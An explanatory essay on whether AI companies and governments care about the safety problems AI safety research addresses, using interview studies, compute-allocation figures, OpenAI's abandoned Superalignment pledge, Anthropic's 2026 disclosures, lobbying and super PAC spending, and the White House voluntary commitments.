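# Do the organisations targeted by AI safety research care about the problems it addresses?

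## What would it mean for an organisation to care about a safety problem?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it is technical. Researchers look for ways to train AI models to do what their developers intend (alignment), to understand what goes on inside a model, or to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The rest concerns law and policy. In October 2021 a staff member at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment with the aim of preventing an existential catastrophe, with about 30 in organisations devoted to the subject, 30 in companies, 30 in universities, 10 working independently and none in government. By 2025 more than a thousand people worked in the wider field, including policy researchers, and governments had set up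 their own institutes.

Most AI safety researchers cannot put their own findings into practice. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, own the most capable models, and governments set the rules those companies work under. If a university researcher finds a way to detect deception in a model, it makes nobody safer until a company uses it and acts on the results. The research therefore has a target organisation, meaning the company or government body whose behaviour it would have to change. People in the field call the steps by which a piece of research would reduce harm its theory of change, and nearly every theory of change involves a target organisation.

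The safety community's hopes for its work depend largely on other people acting on it. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), 17 experts imagined that the community had prevented an AI catastrophe and described how. The group was varied and fairly senior, but not representative. They spoke mostly of technical solutions, a safety mindset spreading among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. Technical solutions have no effect until a developer builds them in, and regulation needs a legislature and an agency willing to enforce it. Basic science is less directly tied to use, but somebody with a model still has to apply it. Four of the experts gave recklessness or lack of care by developers a role in their extinction scenarios. One, Adam Gleave, thought it an open question whether even a reasonably careful company would be enough, so a developer that cares may be necessary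 for safety but not sufficient.

### Motivation as a price

Saying that a company "cares" about a safety problem can mean anything from a chief executive's private worry to a line in a press release, which makes the claim hard to argue about. A more useful notion is motivation, meaning how much an organisation will give up, in money, time, computing power or market share, to reduce a given risk. Motivation in this sense is a matter of degree, and whether a company has any at all is seldom an interesting question. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who had worked on ethics inside technology companies. One of them, a doctoral student with experience at several companies, pointed out that leaders must support an ethics team to some extent, or the team would not exist. The team still lacked staff time, money for labelling data, and the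 authority to demand changes before a launch.

How much an organisation cares also depends on the risk. A developer might spend heavily to stop its chatbot insulting customers and almost nothing to prevent a later model from escaping human control. We can infer little about its spending on one risk from its spending on the other.

Sometimes the price is visible, and it is zero. One of the interviewees had been an intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His job was to assess whether the company should add friction to its AI products to make them more responsible. To win the argument, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving things alone than by slowing users down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. A company that accepts a safeguard only when the safeguard pays for itself is giving up nothing for the sake of the harm.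 (This is one intern's account of one company, of course.)

The definition does not depend on why an organisation gives something up. An organisation that fears a fine can do as much for safety as one whose founder feels morally obliged to act. The motive may not matter to a researcher who wants a technique in use next year, but it matters a great deal if a new government repeals the fine.

Suppose a developer's leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe but refuse to delay a model by a month because they expect a rival to take the lead. In that situation their motivation is low, whatever they feel, and an indifferent company would behave the same way. The two companies would behave differently only if the situation changed. For example, if a law made every rival wait a month as well, the worried company would welcome it, while the indifferent one would oppose it or not care. The view that companies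 care but are constrained and the view that they do not care often predict the same behaviour today, and much of the evidence people offer for one fits the other equally well.

### Who inside the organisation is doing the caring?

Organisations don't have a single will, although this section has so far treated them as if they did. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and heard that engineers and product managers were generally agreeable, but that launch schedules got in the way. Leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, product managers controlled the time and money, and promotions depended on metrics such as revenue or monthly users. One former ethics worker recalled that nobody opposed her suggestions, but they could still fail because there was "just this pressure to get this thing out."

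The researchers interviewed a director at a large company. Academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but he had never consulted the company's fairness team. He saw no need to, he said, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), another interview study, also found that product teams make the final call, sometimes without consulting the ethics staff. Participants from different companies reported that staff had known before release about certain faults in generative AI systems that later filled the news, but that nobody had made fixing them a priority. The people who knew about the faults quite possibly cared, but the companies shipped the products anyway.

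These findings may not fully carry over to frontier developers and catastrophic risk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and the study's account of product managers comes largely from the staff they frustrated. The study is also mostly about fairness, which is a different problem from loss of control, and a company whose founders talk about catastrophe may give its safety staff more power. But launch dates, product metrics and reorganisations are not specific to fairness work. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Where ethics staff depend on personal relationships to get anything done, a reshuffle can suddenly lower an organisation's motivation without anyone having decided to care less.

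Governments are no more unified. Carol Weiss had spent years studying how American officials use research when she gave *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to evaluators of public programmes. She warned them against imagining a "benevolent despot" (the economist James Buchanan's phrase) who reads the findings and carries them out. She argued that most decisions come out of a contest among many parties, and that some have no identifiable moment of decision at all. In those cases, small steps in separate offices close off options until a policy exists, and it looks like a choice only in retrospect. If she was right, we can say what "the government" wants only by specifying which office we mean and when.

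An organisation's motivation to fix a safety problem is therefore best understood as how much it will give up to fix it when a decision is due and people inside the organisation disagree about priorities. This may not match the convictions of any one person there.

### Pressure and inconvenience

Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, offered a simple model of when laboratories adopt safety techniques. In a question-and-answer thread that Redwood held on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, a reader described a scenario set in 2035. Redwood has built tools that make the best AI models far less dangerous with hardly any loss of performance, but too few of the richest laboratories use them, and disaster looms. The reader asked what had happened. Shlegeris answered that laboratories build aligned models if the pressure on them to use sufficiently reliable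 alignment techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them.

He listed five sources of pressure: the laboratory's leaders, employees, investors, regulators and customers. He noted that all five also play a part when companies spend money on animal welfare or on reducing environmental damage. But any of them can also push the other way. The investors in the interviews above, for example, wanted frequent launches. P is best understood as the net pressure, and an organisation's motivation is then the largest inconvenience it will accept under that pressure.

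Shlegeris's account of inconvenience is the more original half. He assumed that the aligned model would perform as well as its rivals and cost no more to train, and asked what could still put a company off. The technique might need different technology. His deliberately silly example was a safe training method that required code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than the Python that machine-learning researchers usually use. The work wouldn't be fundamentally harder, but the existing software libraries are in Python, and an organisation would be extremely reluctant to start again. The technique might also need a more complicated process, or work the organisation is bad at. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers find human labellers annoying to deal with, and so make too little use of methods that keep people in the loop. Finally, it might require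 capable and independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) whose concerns the company takes seriously. The product team would then lose some power, because outsiders would have a real chance of being heard when they object.

A researcher's report that a technique causes no loss of performance covers none of this. It covers only one component of I, and perhaps not the largest.

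Shlegeris then described three ways in which a good technique could go unused.

"They just didn't care" describes the case where pressure is so low that organisations won't adopt even an easy technique. This would have surprised him, because he thought basically all existing laboratories could be persuaded to do fairly easy things, especially if the effective altruism movement, whose donors pay for much of the field, put a substantial share of its resources into a small number of decisions. He was writing about the laboratories of 2021, and new developers have emerged since.

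In the second failure, the laboratories cared somewhat about the problem, but the technique was too inconvenient for them to adopt. Shlegeris thought much of the point of applied alignment research was to prevent this.

In the third case, the technique was not competitive, so a company using it would end up with a weaker or more expensive model. Even a lot of pressure might not be enough to get it adopted, although sufficient pressure could in principle make the whole world adopt it together.

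He guessed, without a calculation, that maybe 30% of the risk from AI accidents lies in cases where researchers had more or less solved alignment in time but the relevant laboratories did not use the solution. These are failures of uptake, where uptake means an organisation changing what it does or decides because of research. Even if his guess is three times too high, such failures would make up a tenth of the accident risk, which is a lot for a problem that better alignment theory alone cannot fix.

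Redwood's own plan was to reduce I. Its staff would test techniques at small scale and fix the practical problems, so that a laboratory could hire people who had already done the work. Shlegeris compared the idea to a fire drill, repeated every year on the most capable models available. He said Redwood had no current plans to increase the pressure. This division of labour is reasonable if most laboratories are in the second situation and care somewhat, but if pressure is close to zero, making a technique five times more convenient achieves very little.

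Shlegeris called the model simple, and it has gaps. It puts all pressure and all inconvenience on a single scale, but one part of a company may feel the pressure while another bears the inconvenience. A chief executive who has promised safety to a regulator does not face the same P and I as a product manager with a launch on Friday. People also act on the inconvenience they expect, and they may be wrong about it. An employee working on trust and safety told Ali and colleagues that product teams often feared his suggestions would make their models less accurate, though he did not find that they did.

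### What adoption can reveal

Under this model, it is also hard to infer an organisation's motivation from the techniques it adopts. Suppose one developer, company A, would give up 3% of its training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) for safety, and another, company B, would give up 0.5%. Outsiders cannot see these figures, only which techniques each company adopts.

| Cost of the technique, as a share of training compute | Company A (would pay up to 3%) | Company B (would pay up to 0.5%) |
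|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | adopts | adopts |
| 1% | adopts | refuses |
| 5% | refuses | refuses |

Suppose company A is willing to pay up to 3% for a safety technique, and company B up to 0.5%. Both would adopt a technique that costs 0.3%, and both could publicise doing so. Both would also refuse one that costs 5%, which may lead a critic to conclude that neither cares. Their decisions would differ only for a technique that costs between 0.5% and 3%, so only such a technique would reveal that A is willing to pay six times as much as B.

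An organisation that adopts a technique requiring a sacrifice of *c* has a motivation of at least *c*, and one that refuses it has a motivation below *c*. Several decisions about techniques requiring different sacrifices can narrow the range. If we know only that A accepted the 1% technique and refused the 5% one, we can conclude only that its motivation is between 1% and 5%.

Real decisions are less predictable, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose an observer gives even odds that an unknown company resembles A or B. If either type would adopt the 0.3% technique with probability 0.95, seeing it adopted leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If a company like A would adopt the 1% technique with probability 0.9 and a company like B with probability 0.1, seeing it adopted moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of A. The numbers are invented, but in each case the odds shift by the ratio of the two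 probabilities. Adopting the 1% technique is therefore a costly signal, an act that an indifferent organisation would be unlikely to take because of what it would have to give up.

Adopting a safeguard is evidence that a company cares about a safety problem only if the company gives up more than it gains. An ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues said that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered instead to help them make a better product. This is a shrewd way to get safeguards adopted, but it means that their adoption isn't evidence that the company cares, since even a company that doesn't care will accept a better product if it loses nothing by it.

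Companies also choose which safety measures to adopt, and they have good reason to start with the least demanding. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) draws on an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley, according to which companies look for practices that the organisation is "not yet doing but is capable of doing." The paper interprets this as a search for reforms that demand relatively little of companies but make them appear ethical. Whatever their motive, if companies adopt the least demanding measures first, a long list of adopted measures may show only that many such measures were available.

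Refusals also need careful interpretation. If a company turns down a technique that costs 1% because its engineers wrongly believe it costs 5%, its motivation could still be 3%. Neither company in the example fits the description "they just didn't care", which would require a refusal at 0.3% or some lower price.

### Using research without acting on it

Organisations can use research without adopting its recommendations. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven meanings of research use. Researchers usually have in mind the one in which an official faces a problem and uses a study to solve it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, Weiss thought this required an unlikely combination of circumstances: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends on information, and clear findings that reach those people while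 they are still deliberating and don't conflict with strong political interests. She found that studies did occasionally affect decisions directly, but these were usually narrow decisions made at a fairly low level.

Later writers on the subject generally sort the uses of research into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

Instrumental use is the direct kind, in which a finding changes a specific decision. The standard AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. The method also made the product far better, so OpenAI probably gained more from using it than it gave up. In 2021, Shlegeris predicted that most further work of this type would come from people who needed it for practical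 purposes.

Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem without settling what they do about it. Weiss thought this kind of use was much more common. In an earlier article, she argued that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. For example, in a 2024 report on AI governance, a British parliamentary committee adopted the idea that an AI model is a "black box", a system whose reasoning nobody may be able to follow, and called this perhaps the technology's most far-reaching challenge. The committee concluded that if people cannot inspect a model's reasoning, they must test its outputs more rigorously. That conclusion depends on a view of AI that researchers had spent years spreading, though it did not come from any single study.

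Symbolic use means citing or sponsoring research to justify a decision already made, or to look responsible. Weiss described government agencies that used research to deflect criticism, or allied themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president, and later the British Parliament, that unspecified recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, the difficulty of understanding what happens inside AI models. The firm used this claim to answer advocates of safety guidelines, misstating safety researchers' results to argue against safety rules. Researchers who study the inside of AI models at the leading companies publicly rejected the claim, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book warning of human extinction. The site isn't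 neutral, but the firm's statement is on the public record.

Political use of research is legitimate when the findings support the case. Weiss counted mobilising support among the ordinary functions of evidence: findings strengthen allies' resolve, win over the undecided and help to build a coalition. But these uses make influence hard to measure. Instrumental use is uptake by definition, purely symbolic use is not, and conceptual use becomes uptake only when a decision eventually changes. That may take years, and by then few people could say which paper started the change.

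### Policy on paper and practice at work

A company can also adopt a safety measure sincerely, in writing, and go on working much as before. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) gives the classic explanation. Organisations adopt the departments, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it helps with the work. These structures often make the work less efficient, and an organisation can avoid this conflict by letting its daily activity differ from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In their examples from public services, hospitals try to ignore data on cure rates, and schools play down measures of what students have learned.

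They did not regard decoupling as fraud, since it depends on good faith. Everyone assumes that colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and people often work hard behind the scenes to make up for what the formal rules fail to do. A decoupled AI safety department could therefore consist entirely of people who care, under an executive who honestly believes that the policy is working.

Ali and colleagues found two forms of this pattern in AI companies. The first is a gap between policy and practice, as with the director who released products without ever consulting the fairness team. The second is a gap between means and ends, where staff follow the procedure but the procedure has little to do with the result. When one ethics worker recommended software that shows how well a model performs for different groups of people, engineers asked him what threshold they had to meet, such as 80% or 85%.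 Often there was no good answer. An engineer who is given a number can meet it without making the model any fairer in a sense that matters.

The study draws on the organisation theorists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell to argue that a gap between means and ends is more likely where outcomes are hard to measure and where public scrutiny would make it embarrassing to ignore a policy openly. Both conditions hold for catastrophic risk, especially the first, because nobody can count the disasters that a test prevented. A developer might carry out every test in its safety framework (its published policy on testing models for dangerous abilities) and be hardly any safer.

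For this reason, the type of measure a company adopts is a poor guide to its motivation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, distinguishes "ethics washing" from real action by whether principles and policies turn into regular practice, not by which measures a company chooses. Lofty principles are easy to write but hard to uphold, and companies adopt them more readily than internal audits, which are harder to carry out. Even an audit can fail to bring about change. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

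To find an organisation's motivation, one therefore has to look at how its work changed, including which launches were delayed, whose budgets shrank and what the product team had to do differently. Outsiders are least likely to get records of these changes. Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations whose formal policies are decoupled from their daily work keep inspection to a minimum and make what remains ceremonial, because a real inspection might expose the gap between the two.

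## What do AI companies' spending and lobbying show about their priorities?

Outsiders can learn something about how a developer divides its computing power, though they rarely learn which launches it delayed for safety. In the registration filing it made before selling shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic told investors that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If both statements are accurate, Anthropic gives up a chance to earn money or train a better model when it uses chips for safety experiments.

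A company's safety budget can mislead us about its motivation. Some safety work pays for itself because customers prefer models that follow instructions, so a large budget may involve no sacrifice. A company with a small budget may be willing to pay a lot for a real reduction in risk but doubt that more research would achieve it.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to give the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

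It was also a fifth of a fixed amount, which did not grow with the company. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. Suppose its compute grew at the same rate and the team held a fifth of the 2023 machines throughout. The team's share of everything OpenAI was running would be 20% at the start, 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. So OpenAI could have kept its word to the letter and still, by the summer of 2026, have been giving the problem less than 1% of its compute. (If "secured" included machines on order, the share would have fallen more slowly at first.)

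According to anonymous sources who knew the team, OpenAI did not keep its word even in this sense. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never came close to 20%, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. Leike had said something similar publicly when he resigned a few days earlier, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left in the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its planned four years, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. That August, a former employee told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left.

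OpenAI refused the team's requests for more compute, so it can't easily defend a small safety share by saying, as companies often do, that safety research doesn't need much. The refusals put an upper limit on what OpenAI's leaders would give up for this kind of research in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT's success had made processors scarce. They don't show that the limit was zero, and they concern only one team. OpenAI had other people working on safety, including some who made its products harder to misuse.

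In the month the Superalignment team broke up, Bengio and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company could meet this standard without meeting OpenAI's, or the reverse, because the paper's covers money, including salaries, while OpenAI promised compute, and "ethical use" includes much that the team did not work on. Still, a third is far above anything a frontier developer has disclosed.

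### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and urged other developers to do the same. One of its three measures was how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it chose this measure because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. In one week of July, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety.

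Research compute is only part of the total. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% in that half-year therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users combined. Safety's share of the total was about 3% if research took half of all compute, and a little over 4% if research took the whole 73%.

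This is a lot of money. Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, so 3% would be around $300 million in three months. The whole bill was $433 million for all of 2023. Researchers who want experiments done may care mostly about the dollar amount, but the share is more useful for judging the company's motivation because it compares its spending on safety with its spending on everything else.

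Anthropic cautioned that the share does not measure its total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This is a fair point, since a researcher who spends a month reading a model's outputs for signs of deception may use almost no compute, while a single training run can use a great deal. A figure for safety staff or salaries would help show how much this matters.

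It is also unclear what Anthropic counted as safety. A company could classify work like reinforcement learning from human feedback as either safety or product development, honestly or dishonestly. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want limits on the compute that companies may use to make models more capable, and they expect companies to reframe their work to escape them. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research pass as something else.

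Better auditing would help somewhat. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and publish the totals by type of use. They think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In their hypothetical example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and an auditor would still detect the change with an error of that size. But the same error could be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures, which would make it riskier to relabel other work as safety, though the evaluators would still have to decide what counts as safety.

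Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is relevant to a common excuse for low spending, that shareholders would not accept more. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so new shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. New shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and keep staff.

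In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the company's share prospectus worrying. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that it will not slow its research unless the rest of the industry does too. A prospectus is written for investors with lawyers' help, so its tone is weak evidence of what the founders believe. The refusal to slow down alone is better evidence because it concerns conduct, but a company could refuse whether or not it cared about the danger.

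### What would a larger share buy?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a single AI developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the reference allocation, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The developer takes 18 months (the "takeoff period") to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Under the reference allocation, the probability that people permanently lose control of AI during those months is 75%.

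The hazard at any moment is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from each month spent at a given level of capability, *k* is the danger from each step up in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Because *S* is in the exponent, safety knowledge gained early cuts every later hazard by the same proportion. If the hazards over the whole period total *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

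Extra safety compute brings diminishing returns. At the reference allocation, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns some things by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so raising that share from 5% to 14.8% almost triples safety compute but speeds up learning by only about 36%.

If the developer takes the extra compute from customers, new models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes the compute from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability. But the developer also spends longer at each level with a model that might go wrong, and customers wait longer for better models and for the research chips that become free once the work is finished.

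At the allocation where Gan compares the two sources, taking a unit of compute from research cuts the hazard by 25% more than taking one from customers, but each percentage point taken from research delays completion by about three days. If customers could use more than 63.5% of the total compute after completion, the extra safety isn't worth the delay, and it is better to take the compute from customers. Otherwise, some should come from research as well.

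Gan's main comparison lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

| Allocation | Research | Safety | Customers | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, most of it early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
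| Research pays, constant shares (if customers could never use more than 45%) | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

A finer schedule does slightly better. It starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and cuts that share back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, with all the extra compute taken from customers. This lowers the probability to 51%, which means *H* has roughly halved.

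Gan acknowledges that these inputs are assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split. The most important assumption is how effective safety research is. Gan set it so that a twelve-month pause at the beginning would lower the probability from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and a less optimistic figure would make the estimated reduction smaller. The starting probability has less effect on the proportional reduction, since the same approach lowers 25% to 14% and 5% to 2.6%.

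Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, whatever the total. A developer might reply that the total matters instead, because if its compute doubles every six months, a constant 5% share gives safety researchers twice as much compute six months later, when AI systems may also be doing much of the research. But capability research gets the same doubling and automated help, so this reply works only if safety research benefits more from them, or if safety problems get harder more slowly than safety resources grow.

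The model doesn't show what any company wants, because the developer in it carries out a regulator's plan and has no aims of its own. But we can use it to estimate how much service a company would have to give up to reduce the risk of catastrophe by a given amount. If a company's leaders accepted Gan's inputs and still wouldn't give up two months' worth of service to cut the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points, their motivation to prevent it would be very low. Leaders who thought safety research much less effective might refuse without being indifferent. So to infer motivation from a budget, we also need to know what the people setting it think the money would achieve. If anything, Gan's reference split overstates the share companies devote to safety, since it gives safety 5% of all compute and Anthropic's figures imply 3% or 4%.

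### Counting publications

Most developers have disclosed nothing comparable about compute, so in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* Lennart Finke used data that outsiders can collect. He gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He gave only the titles to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety if its safety probability was above one half, then fitted a trend for each company.

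OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly falling, which surprised Finke. People in his social circle ranked Anthropic first for safety, and he concluded that its reputation came mostly from its work around 2023. He thought someone new to the question might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally based on recent output alone. The differences between companies were uncertain, because the margins of error overlapped or nearly did even at a lenient standard.

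A commenter soon pointed out that Finke's program did not cover Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety posts. Finke agreed and said he would probably have to produce a second version. The omission lowers Anthropic's measured share, and it could account for the whole decline if the company moved more of its safety writing to that blog over time.

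Another commenter pointed out that a company's publications can misrepresent how much of its work is on safety, a problem that more data would not fix. Frontier developers rarely publish the work that improves their best models, because rivals would use it, but they publish safety research fairly freely. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects. Safety then makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its work. If the company later publishes more about its products, safety's share of publications falls even if no staff have changed projects. Finke considered an explanation of this kind for Anthropic's trend.

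He acknowledged these weaknesses, and said that the count was accurate but that its connection to what he wanted to know was doubtful. He recommended the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, as a much better version of the exercise. Even a complete publication count is weak evidence of motivation, because publishing takes little effort once the research is done and brings a company credit. The count also doesn't show how much the research cost or whether anyone changed a model because of it.

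### Political money

AI companies spend little on politics compared with compute. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums are weak evidence of what either company would sacrifice, and the disclosures list the subjects of lobbying but not which side the company took. The companies' positions on particular bills are better evidence of their priorities.

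If fear of rivals keeps a company from taking more precautions, it should support a rule that binds them all. California's SB 1047 tested this in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to legal action if they failed to. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety practices.

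The endorsement required little of Anthropic, since the company already published much of what the law required and the law would make competitors do the same. Anthropic's more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes the company's support for state transparency laws but argues that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments must play a larger part. This is better evidence of concern, because tougher rules would also bind Anthropic, but it isn't conclusive. A leading company with a large legal department may find strict rules easier to comply with than a smaller rival would, and may support them for that reason.

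The large sums spent on the 2026 midterm elections came through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise unlimited money but may not give it directly to candidates. Leading the Future, the best known of those opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Most of this was investors' money, and Brockman's donation was his own, so it is wrong to call the $100 million "OpenAI's lobbying budget". OpenAI is still connected to the group through Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs and helped to found Leading the Future.

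Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, went through its accounts less than three weeks before the elections. Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, which together make about half of the launch figure. It had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Conway reportedly regretted giving at all. The group had spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. (Hashim and Irwin write for the newsletter Transformer, whose own reporting helped to stir up the staff protests, so they were not bystanders.)

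The withdrawn $25 million shows that executives' spending can be a poor measure of what a company wants. OpenAI's Brockman wanted to fund a campaign against regulation, but many of the company's employees wanted the opposite. Some of them, like some Anthropic employees, gave money to the other side.

That side was growing by October. Guardrails Alliance had just reported $1.65 million in new donations and had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, a new group, announced $4 million in spending. Anthropic backed Public First with the company's own money, announcing a $20 million donation in February 2026. In October, Public First added $3 million to what it had already given a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

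Anthropic's $20 million is stronger evidence of its political direction than a press release, because spending it made the company powerful enemies. But it was a small sacrifice, since Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than five hours at the rate Josh You gives for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic may also have expected to gain something, since customers and safety-minded recruits like a company that campaigns for safeguards.

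The text of a bill shows more about what a company wants than a donation does. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with doing admirable things at substantial cost, but found the draft disappointing. It was a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others, and it would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing. A company worried about catastrophe and a company that wanted fewer rules could both reasonably want one national rule in place of fifty. Anthropic's motive would be clearer from how much the federal rule required of the company, compared with the state laws it replaced.

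## Do AI companies keep safety promises once they become costly?

A company's lobbying shows what it wants the law to require, but promises about its own conduct are easier to check, because anyone can compare them with what the company later did. A developer that promises to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous gives up nothing at first. Once a model reaches the danger threshold, the developer may lose months of work and its lead over rivals if it keeps the promise. OpenAI did not keep its 20% compute pledge when processors ran short, according to people who knew the team, but we can infer little about other companies from one broken pledge.

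### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

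*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company got a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

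The 17% is best understood as a measure of disclosure, because a company that published nothing scored zero, whatever it did in private. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly. This matters most for model weights, because a company with good defences has a reason not to describe them, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

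The scores can also overstate how much the commitments changed a company's behaviour. Some indicators are easy to meet, such as doing some research on AI safety or taking steps to protect children. A developer that already did these things before 2023 would get the points without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment. OpenAI's 83% is evidence that it did most of what it promised, but not that it had to give up much to do so.

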